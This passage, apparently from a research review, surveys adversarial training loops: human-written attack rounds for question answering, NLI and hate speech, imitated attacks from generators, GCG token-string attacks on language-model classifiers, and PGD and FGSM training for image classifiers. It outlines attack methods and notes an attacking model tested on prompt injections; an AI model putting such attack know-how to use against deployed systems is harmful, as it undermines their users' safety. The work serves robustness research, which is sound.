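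Training only on adversarial questions that had fooled the model worked worse than training on a random sample of adversarial questions. On SQuAD, a widely used question set, BERT scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on the random sample, and 42.6% after training only on the questions that had fooled it. One likely reason is that writers stop asking about whatever the model handles well. In the validation data, the ordinary set contained 148 questions beginning with "when", the random adversarial sample contained 103, and the set that had fooled BERT contained 50. A classifier trained on the last set gets little practice on easy questions about dates. Wallace and colleagues trained on every verified hypothesis, whether or not it fooled the model, so their gains may not carry over to a loop that keeps only the examples the target model gets wrong.

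They suspected that a single round was the problem and that many rounds would improve accuracy on non-adversarial tests. They were right when the test used the same ten paragraphs, with hypotheses written by researchers who had no model to fool. The gains disappeared on other material. On HANS, which tests whether classifiers rely on shared words to decide if one sentence follows from another, all three groups' data gave about the same accuracy as no new data. The same was true on the mismatched part of MNLI, a large NLI dataset, which uses kinds of writing absent from the dataset's training portion.

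The MNLI result is weak evidence because the starting model had already trained on other parts of MNLI and had limited room to improve. The HANS result is more troubling because training on the adversarial data brought no improvement, even though that data contained fewer examples that a model could get right by relying on shared words.

The two experiments also differ in the number of questions per passage. Kaushik and colleagues' training set for BERT had 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, or about three per passage. Wallace and colleagues had fewer examples in total but about 700 per passage. Their writers could cover most of the possible questions about their ten passages, and this density may explain the gain as much as the repeated rounds do. Nobody has run 20 rounds with thousands of passages, so the evidence supports using more rounds to remedy narrow gains only where the test uses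 the same passages as the training data.

### How much one round teaches about the next

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) has fewer rounds but far more passages, and gives a better view of whether training on past attacks helps against new ones. It contains about 163,000 training examples on more than 10,000 passages, collected over three rounds. Writers received a passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the target model would mislabel. They had up to five tries in round one and ten in later rounds. The target was BERT in round one and a group of stronger RoBERTa models after that.

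The share of hypotheses that fooled the target and passed verification fell from 18.3% in round one to 8.1% in round two, then rose slightly to 8.6% in round three, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text. The share fell again in round three, to 6.9%, on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the earlier rounds. Verification failed to confirm 38% of the target's apparent errors in round one and about half in the two later rounds, which fits the prediction that wrong labels make up more of the hard set as the target improves.

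Each round's test set consists entirely of examples that fooled that round's target, so the target is bound to score low on it. BERT, the target in round one, got every example in that round's test set wrong before it trained on any of the new data. It wasn't the target in the other two rounds, so its scores on those test sets are more informative. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on the three test sets as training data are added, compared with 33% for guessing.

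| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLI data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training BERT on data from the first two rounds raised its accuracy on the third round's attacks by less than five points, to the level of guessing. Adding round three's own training data raised it by almost 13 more. Some of that difference comes from the new kinds of text in round three and the size of its training set, which had more examples than the other two rounds together. But the same pattern appears in round two, where round one's data added less than four points and round two's own data added nearly 13.

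The new data barely hurt accuracy on ordinary inputs, probably because Nie and colleagues kept training on the ordinary data too. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI, another standard NLI dataset, with or without the adversarial rounds, and BERT lost about a point on MNLI.

The team also tried the finished models on diagnostic tests that other researchers had built, with uneven gains. RoBERTa's score rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning, but stayed at about 62% on negation and fell from 67.9% to 67.4% on a test with misleading word overlap. The largest gain was on a weakness that the writers had attacked often. Numbers appeared in 38% of the round-one examples that the team analysed and 32% of those from round two.

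The test sets were still hard in 2024, when *Lost in Inference* found that even the largest language models it tested scored no higher than 70% on them.

### Hate speech in English and German

Vidgen and colleagues worked on a task closer to real moderation, and most of their improvement came early. The writers' success rate at fooling the target model dropped steeply at first, then barely moved between round three (27.8%) and round four (27.7%). The fourth target model scored about a point higher than the third on posts from rounds two and four, and about a point lower on posts from round three. The writers' growing skill may hide some of the target's progress, but the scores on fixed test sets suggest there wasn't much.

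Newer attacks weren't better training data either. Each round had 10,000 to 11,000 posts, so models trained on a single round are roughly comparable. On the round-four test, a model trained only on round-two posts scored 74.9, and one trained only on round-four posts scored 69.6. The round-two model also beat the round-three model on the round-three test, 77.4 to 74.1. Nie and colleagues found the reverse in natural language inference, where each example from later rounds was more useful for training.

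Round two may have done so well because Vidgen and colleagues gave its writers a list of 22 known weaknesses to exploit. Labelling may matter too. Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.55 and then 0.52, as posts moved from open insults towards hints. Some of the later labels may be wrong, and others may record one of several reasonable readings.

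The results on HateCheck are more favourable, with accuracy rising from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. But HateCheck isn't fully independent of the training data, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that a good score on it shows only that a model lacks particular faults.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024), a German successor, varied how people found hard examples. In round one, annotators wrote freely. In round two, they checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' posts. In round three, the researchers ran the target classifier on a million newspaper sentences and had people review those it flagged as hateful, nearly all of which were false alarms. In round four, annotators edited difficult posts to reverse their labels.

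After all four rounds, scores had risen by 18 to 20 points on the project's own test set and on the German version of HateCheck. Earlier rounds contributed more than later ones, and performance on ordinary web posts dropped slightly after round two. Goldzycher and colleagues also compared samples of 800 examples from each round. The newspaper sentences, almost all harmless, made the target worse at recognising hate, and its accuracy on direct threats fell by 27 percentage points. A mixed sample of the same size lowered that accuracy by seven points and gave more consistent results across tests. Changing the search method every round therefore didn't prevent diminishing returns, but relying on one method could be worse.

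### The price of a hard example

Wallace and colleagues paid about twice as much for adversarial examples as for ordinary ones, because adversarial examples take longer to write and verify. Their 20 rounds against an updated model therefore cost about as much as 40 rounds of ordinary collection would have. They didn't run 40 ordinary rounds, but performance with ordinary data had levelled off so early that another 20 rounds would probably not have closed the gap of roughly five points. For a developer who can pay for only four rounds, ordinary data was cheaper and gave better results.

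Nie and colleagues' figures support the prediction that later rounds cost more. Their writers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in round one and 6.4 in round two, and the average time for each verified error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. At $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay, the writing time alone for each error would cost $0.83 in round one and $1.48 in round two.

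Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies, and collected more than 150,000 questions. Only about 26,000 went into their two training sets of successful attacks. A random sample of attempts made better training data than the successes alone, so discarding the failed attempts wastes money and makes the training data less varied.

These costs help explain why later projects train models to imitate human attacks or to invent their own. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) observes that automated generation has reduced the need for human annotation in NLI. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained through self-play, that succeeded much more often than human attackers on one collection of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model reads. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the model better than people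 at attacking in general.

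## Text classifiers trained on machine-written attacks

A generator that imitates human attackers can turn one paid round of attacks into hundreds of thousands of new training examples. These examples are useful if a classifier trained on them does better against attacks that people write later. Sinha and colleagues tested this with data from two of the projects in which people wrote the attacks, Nie and colleagues' on natural language inference (NLI) and Vidgen and colleagues' on hate speech.

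### Imitating one round to prepare for the next

The researchers trained the NLI target, BERT-Large, on ordinary NLI data and then on the 16,946 training examples from Nie and colleagues' first round. They built both generators on T5, a language model about as good at NLI as the target, so that any gain would come from the imitated attacks and not from a more capable model's knowledge.

The simpler generator, direct imitation (DI), learns to reproduce the hypothesis a person wrote for a given premise and label. It can then write up to 100 new hypotheses for each original.

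The other generator, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE), also steers towards the intended label. A small classifier uses T5's internal activations to estimate which label the unfinished hypothesis fits. Before each new word, the program adjusts T5's weights in ten small steps to make the intended label more likely. Many of the results recombine phrases from human attacks. For example, ICE combined a hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort into the claim that Crystal Mountain's population grew from 2010 to 2016. A generation run took about 100 hours on graphics processors.

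The table shows the target's percentage accuracy on human attacks from all three rounds. Guessing would give about 33%. Neither the target nor the generators had trained on anything from rounds two and three. Three other generators serve as comparisons. TextFooler replaces influential words with near-synonyms, BERT-Attack does the same with substitutes that BERT proposes, and CT-GAN trains a generator and a classifier against each other.

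| Generated data added | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| DI, imitating ordinary NLI data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE, imitating ordinary NLI data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| DI, imitating round 1 attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, imitating round 1 attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

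The imitated attacks helped about as much as another round of human-written ones. When Sinha and colleagues gave the target the 45,460 human-written examples from round two instead of ICE examples, it scored 41.6% on round two and 38.4% on round three, slightly less than with ICE. Adding ICE examples helped less when the target already had both human rounds, raising accuracy on round three by 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 for the target that had only round one.

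All of these scores are low, and part of the gain comes from the target starting below chance, because people wrote the later rounds to fool models similar to it. On round three, random guessing would have scored about four points above the target's starting score. The target trained on ICE's imitations of ordinary data scored within a point of chance on all three tests, so it may have done little more than guess.

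CT-GAN is the closest of these methods to a co-trained loop. It alternated ten times between training a generator to fool the classifier and training the classifier on the generator's output. The generated hypotheses were mostly phrases copied from the premise. A copied phrase follows from the premise, so copies labelled "contradiction" or "neutral" had the wrong label, and training on them may have taught the classifier to reject statements taken straight from the premise.

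Hardening also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. On the SNLI dataset, the target's accuracy fell from 90% to 82% after training on the human attacks and to 75% after training on the ICE examples. On MNLI, it fell from 86% to 77% and 66%, respectively. Nie and colleagues avoided most of this loss by including ordinary data in training. After training on TextFooler's output, the target scored 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI, far below chance. That model had a problem beyond failing to resist attacks, so its poor scores in the table are weak evidence against synonym attacks in general.

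On hate speech, the benefit was small enough to be chance. The researchers imitated Vidgen and colleagues' second round and measured AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random hateful post as more hateful than a random harmless one. DI raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on that round but didn't help on later rounds. ICE raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 on round three and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round four, gains of about one standard error each.

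### New attackers against the finished model

In both tasks, the later attacks were a fixed collection that people had written against other models. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt to the hardened targets, but they didn't ask anyone to try.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports such a test for models that find the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers trained BART, a language model, to write questions, using 10,000 ordinary questions and AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people had written to fool three earlier models. Their program then picked out phrases likely to be answers in Wikipedia passages, had BART write a question for each phrase, and discarded or relabelled doubtful question-answer pairs.

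Crowd workers fooled the model trained with these extra questions 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 17.6% for the best model trained without them. The extra questions also improved results on nine of 12 question sets from other sources. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, models trained on adversarial questions had usually done worse on such sets than models trained on ordinary ones, possibly because the adversarial training sets contained no ordinary questions.

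But generated questions couldn't replace human-written ones. On questions that people had written to fool BERT, a model trained on 87,598 generated questions scored 44.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, while a model trained on 117,599 human-written questions scored 65.3.

These attackers could adapt to the finished model, but they were crowd workers, like the people whose questions the generator had imitated. Attackers with other methods or more time might have found weaknesses that both groups missed.

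### How many generated examples help

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of generated examples, using DI. The table again gives percentage accuracy on the human attacks.

| Generated examples | Per human attack | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 36.5 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 42.9 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
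| 200,000 | 12 | 45.0 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| 400,000 | 24 | 45.1 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| 850,000 | 50 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 1,600,000 | 94 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 |

On round three, the first 1,000 examples account for 6.8 points of the 10.7-point gain, and the next 399,000 add only 1.2. Most of the improvement on round two comes between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. On round one, small numbers of examples lower the target's accuracy, which doesn't get back above its starting level until 200,000 examples. Accuracy peaks on all three tests at about 50 generated examples per human attack and then falls, although it stays above the starting level on the two later rounds.

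The researchers offer two explanations for the fall, which may both apply. The generator may make more labelling errors as it writes more hypotheses from the same material, perhaps because it has to use less likely wordings. The target may also overfit to the peculiarities of generated text and become worse at handling human attacks. Better label checking would help with the labelling errors, and stopping earlier or varying the generator would help with the overfitting. The two effects can't be separated in this experiment because nobody measured how label accuracy changed with the number of examples.

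Sinha and colleagues call the result inconclusive. In the run with 850,000 examples, the target usually reached its best validation accuracy after about 30% of them, or roughly 255,000. A smaller run with 200,000 examples scored about three points lower on each test. Because 255,000 is not much more than 200,000, something other than the amount of training data probably explains part of the difference.

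Chance could explain the final drop, which is only 1.2 and 1.4 points on the two later rounds. In one training run, validation accuracy varied between 33.3% and 42.2% across checkpoints. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained DI on 8,192 human attacks, about half of the total, and used it to write 10,000 examples. The resulting target scored 36.6% on round two. A target trained on the same number of examples from a generator trained on all the human attacks scored 32.3%. The additional human data probably didn't make the generator worse, so differences of four points may mean little. The flattening between 100,000 and 400,000 examples is more believable than the final drop.

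Giving DI more human attacks to imitate also brought diminishing returns. With 10,000 generated examples in each case, accuracy on round three was 28.9% when DI had trained on 100 human attacks, 36.1% with 1,024 and 36.6% with 8,192. A developer with a small budget could stop collecting human attacks fairly early, though 100 were too few to help on any test.

Results in question answering are similar. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, writing several questions about the same answer consistently gave worse results than writing one, despite the additional data. The choice of answers mattered more than the number of questions. On questions written to fool BERT, a model scored 40.2 after training on nearly a million questions about phrases selected by a grammatical tagger, and 46.8 after training on 393,000 questions about phrases chosen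 by a trained selector.

### Labels and other signs of quality

Developers would like to know which generator's output will help before they train on it. Researchers commonly look for correct labels, a high attack success rate and similarity to real attacks. Sinha and colleagues checked all three measures. They themselves rated the labels of 100 examples from each generator, and calculated success rates only on examples with correct labels. The table gives percentages for a target trained on the first human round.

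| Generator | Correct labels | Attack success rate | Round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51 | 98 | 27.9 |
| DI | 39 | 87 | 39.1 |
| ICE | 78 | 88 | 43.4 |

DI improved the target but TextFooler didn't, even though TextFooler had more correct labels than DI and the highest success rate. TextFooler's output was also closer than DI's to the human attacks of round two, according to MAUVE, a statistical measure of how similar two sets of texts are.

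These results show that a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee useful training data, though the measures may still be informative. The researchers found no significant correlation between any measure and later accuracy, but with so few datasets, even a strong relationship could fail to reach significance. The TextFooler model's collapse on ordinary inputs also distorts the comparison. Of the two imitators, ICE had twice as many correct labels and did better on round two, but there was almost no difference on round three.

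DI's labels were, surprisingly, good enough to learn from, even though only 39% were right and choosing randomly among the three labels would get about a third right. If the mistakes were evenly divided, each wrong label appeared about 30% of the time, so the right one was still the most common. That small surplus may be enough over hundreds of thousands of examples, because random mistakes partly cancel out. A classifier learns a false rule when the mistakes are consistent, as with CT-GAN's mislabelled copies.

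DI's success limits the earlier argument that a loop increasingly selects wrong labels. That argument covers only how many wrong labels end up in the hard set, and not how much damage they do. It also applies mainly once the target is more accurate than the labels, but this target misclassified 87% of DI's correctly labelled examples. Keeping only the examples on which target and label disagreed would have raised the share of correct labels from 39% to about 50%, assuming that the mistakes of both are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes.

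Studies of other generators report very different error rates, partly because they measure different things. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning of a text. TextFooler did best of four attacks, but only 24% of its substitutions got an average rating of at least "somewhat agree" when workers saw them in context. Most attacks change several words, and one bad substitution is enough to change the text's meaning. If each substitution independently has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that all of them do is about 6% for two substitutions and 1% for three. After accounting for how many words the attacks changed, the researchers estimated that 96–99% of successful attacks altered the meaning.

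The calculation wrongly assumes that substitutions are independent, but Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too lenient. A change of meaning also doesn't always change the label. A review that calls a comedy "faintly executed" instead of "poorly executed" is odd but still negative. TextFooler can therefore change the meaning of nearly every text it attacks while about half of the labels stay correct.

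Generators that imitate harder examples seem to produce more wrong labels. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* checked 30 questions from each version of its generator. Only 70–77% were valid after training on adversarial questions alone, compared with 90% after training on ordinary questions and 93% after training on both. The generator often wrote a well-formed question whose right answer wasn't the intended one. The samples are small, but they suggest that ordinary data can improve the labels of generated attacks as well as protect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

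### More examples from a weaker attack

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether running a weak generator for longer could make up for its weakness. They used DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters in important words, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's.

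The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on examples from one attack or the other. They then tested each trained model on PWWS, a synonym attack not used in training. The table gives the percentage of PWWS attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Hardened with | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2 | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 19.6 | 28.0 | 39.9 |
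| TextFooler | 27.5 | 45.0 | 45.7 |

They then trained with DeepWordBug for 20 passes over the data instead of five, which gave the model four times as many examples. Accuracy against PWWS and TextFooler fluctuated but never reached the level achieved with five passes of TextFooler. DeepWordBug needs about a fifth as much time per example as TextFooler, so the longer run would have saved little time even if it had worked.

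Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the limit to coverage. In the model's internal representation of the texts, DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's spread along the boundary between the two categories. The researchers' measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews, but the difference was only 6% on inoffensive tweets. The measure also adds up distances over all successful examples, so an attack that succeeds more often scores higher. Coverage remains a plausible explanation, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

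A crude generator can work well if it covers the weaknesses that real attacks exploit. In the same project, the researchers hardened detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) with an attack called PGD, which makes small changes to the numbers describing network traffic. None of the altered examples could have been real traffic, because they broke rules such as the minimum size of a packet. Even so, hardening with PGD raised accuracy against FENCE, an attack that obeys those rules, to 100% on all three datasets. On one of them, accuracy had been 0%. PGD changed every number it was free to change, including the ones that FENCE relied on. On malware detection, the unrealistic attacks changed files in different directions from the realistic one, and hardening with them gave little or no protection against it.

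Hauser and colleagues also found that a method that takes little compute can protect against TextFooler. During training, they replaced important words at random with others of loosely similar meaning, without running any attack. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news articles and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews. The method used the same kind of substitution as TextFooler, and the results don't show whether it protects against people, who can rewrite a whole sentence.

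### More rounds against a search algorithm

Wrong labels make it hard to tell how much of the limit comes from coverage. Howe and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their attacks only insert a short string of tokens into a text, which leaves its correct label unchanged. The design of two of their tasks guarantees that the label stays the same, and for the other tasks they checked a sample of texts by hand.

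In each round, they used GCG, the gradient-guided attack, to create 200 attacked texts and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the target on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data, favoring recent attacks and those with the highest error. With a fixed number of search steps, GCG almost never succeeded in later rounds, so they increased the number from 8 to 64 during training.

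Most of the improvement came early. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved. The models also remained robust when GCG's search was doubled to 128 steps, and the training made them more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. Robustness to BEAST was still improving when training ended.

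Increasing model size alone did not reliably make classifiers more robust. Before any adversarial training, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training improved large and small models at similar rates, so the large ones kept any initial advantage in robustness but didn't extend it.

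The models' robustness depended on where the attack string appeared. During training, GCG had always put its tokens at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved them to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with each round or stopped improving. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. They ran this last test only once because it required a lot of compute, and the largest models had trained for only five rounds. Still, the search algorithm and the labels were the same as in training, so the most likely cause is that the training data had no attacks at that position. Generating attacks at varied positions would probably fix this gap, but the developer would first have to know that position mattered.

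## Image classifiers trained on their own worst cases

Developers can use an image classifier to generate attacks for its own training. A picture is a grid of numbers, and the classifier's gradients (how fast its error changes as each number changes) indicate which small adjustments would make its answer worse. Calculating the gradients takes one pass back through the network, so developers can attack the current version of the classifier at every training step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained for about 150,000 steps and created new attacks at nearly all of them, while the experiments with human writers ran for at most 20 rounds.

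Labeling also takes no extra work, because a change too small to alter what a picture shows leaves the original label correct. These are about the best conditions a training loop could have, but accuracy under attack still levels off well below accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Searching a small ball

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of this training as a minimum over a maximum:

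min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its label, θ is the classifier's parameters, and L is its loss, a measure of error. δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to each picture, and the outer minimum is over parameters, to make the average of those worst-case losses as low as possible. If that average came close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the classifier.

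S is usually an ℓ∞ ball, so each color value in the picture can change by at most ε. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and sets ε to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the picture.
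2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every color value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that needs less computation than projected gradient descent (PGD), because it takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) estimates that training against PGD with N steps typically takes N times as long as ordinary training.

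Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD misses much more damaging attacks elsewhere in the ball. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. A single run therefore finds an attack about as damaging as any that other gradient-based searches are likely to find. The experiment can't rule out a few isolated points with a much higher loss.

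Coverage of the ball is then nearly complete, so the term for uncovered attacks in the earlier formula is close to zero. But the target still makes many errors on covered attacks. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of a classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD.

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
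| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

The classifier got half of the test pictures wrong under the same attack it had trained against. Making the attack's search almost three times as long lowered its accuracy by only four more percentage points, so attacks that the training search missed explain little of the error.

Robustness depends partly on the size of the network. A robust classifier has to give the right answer for every point in a ball around each picture, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up assigning every picture to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. Training for robustness also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for a wide network trained only on ordinary pictures.

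Later studies usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. Accuracy tends to be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### When training weakens the attack

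FGSM works well if the loss changes roughly linearly across the ball of allowed perturbations. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM's pictures either by making the target robust or by bending the loss surface near each picture so that the gradient no longer points toward a damaging change. In the second case, the attack success rate falls because the attack has become weak.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier against FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It then classified 76.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 88.7% of those attacked with an ε of 8, so the attack had failed. They called this effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to choose its change to the picture, and the classifier can learn to infer the label from that change.

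They recommended attacks that don't use the true label, such as a single step toward the class that the target classifier ranks as least likely. Training on this attack removed the suspicious score but left the classifier vulnerable to repeated steps. It scored 77.3% on unaltered pictures and 73.4% on pictures attacked with a single step. When they repeated the same kind of step several times, accuracy at an ε of 8 fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a classifier with no adversarial training.

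Label leaking may not be caused by using the true label, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with attacks that don't use that label. The paper attributes it to training on single-step attacks, which can bend the loss surface so far that a step along the gradient lowers the loss.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured how weak the attack had become. One step toward the least likely class produced about 19% as much loss as a multi-step attack against an ordinary network, but 7% against the network that Kurakin and colleagues had hardened. Pictures altered using the hardened network's own gradients fooled it 26.6% of the time, while those altered using a separate, ordinary network's gradients fooled it 36.3% of the time. An attacker without access to the hardened network could therefore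 fool it more often than the attack used to train it.

Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. To prevent it, they add attacks calculated on other, fixed networks, which the target's training can't weaken. One of their hardened networks won the first round of a 2017 competition, where other teams attacked it without access to its internals. They don't claim that the method protects against attackers with that access.

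### A collapse within one epoch

Single-step training can also seem to work for a while and then fail suddenly, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a CIFAR-10 classifier during FGSM training. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training pictures), its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

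This is a clear reversal. A developer who measured accuracy only against the training loop's own attack would see it double in the same epoch that real robustness disappeared. The earlier FGSM scores and the small gap between the two losses gave little warning.

The outcome depends on small details of the attack. Wong and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy and training time.

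| Attack used in training | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

The two classifiers with no robustness did best on unaltered pictures, so ordinary accuracy wouldn't have revealed the failure either.

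Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the quality of the search for attacks made the difference in training, and that the variety of the attacks mattered little. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied, which would have made catastrophic overfitting strong evidence that a loop fails when its generator's output is too uniform. FGSM moves every color value to the edge of its allowed range, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the variety from PGD by making it do the same at the end of its search. Training against this restricted PGD gave 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. FGSM training ended at zero.

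They found a simpler explanation, that the random start helps by making the average change smaller. A straight line approximates the loss better over a short distance, so FGSM remains a reasonable attack for longer. With early stopping, reducing FGSM's step from 8 to 7 without a random start gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start. The random start also stopped working for larger changes, and accuracy fell to zero at an ε of 10.

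*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. Longer training can therefore undo a fix that seemed to work in a short run. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a classifier can recover if developers switch to PGD for a few batches whenever collapse begins. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty that keeps gradients consistent across the ball of allowed perturbations, which prevented the collapse in their experiments.

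*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 still gave 84.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and zero under AutoAttack. The paper's single-step method avoided this collapse. Its accuracy was 51.3% under PGD with 50 steps, a fairly strong test, but 42.4% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result overstated robustness by about nine points.

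Optimising a flawed adversarial training objective more fully can make a classifier less robust. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) retested a published defense that added another training objective to FGSM training. With the published learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, the defense scored 96.4% on MNIST under FGSM and 54.8% under PGD. With a lower rate, accuracy rose to 98.0% under FGSM but fell to 1.2% under PGD. The published version had apparently kept some robustness only because training had not fully optimised its objective.

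Developers can detect these failures with little compute by running PGD on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch. Preventing them usually requires more search steps during training, which takes more compute. Even then, the classifier can overfit to a strong attack.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers against ten-step PGD and continued long after most of the improvement had occurred. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely raises test error this way, and developers commonly train for as long as they can.

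The same thing happened on other datasets. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified under ℓ∞ attacks, with an ε of 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
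| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The lowest error is slightly too low because Rice and colleagues selected it using the test images. However, the gap is more than six points on every dataset, which is too large for this selection to explain.

In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the attack remains strong. The classifier keeps getting better at resisting it on the training images, but those gains stop carrying over to new images. PGD can generate new perturbations indefinitely, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images to apply them to. A shortage of images can therefore limit a training loop even when its generator can keep producing new attacks.

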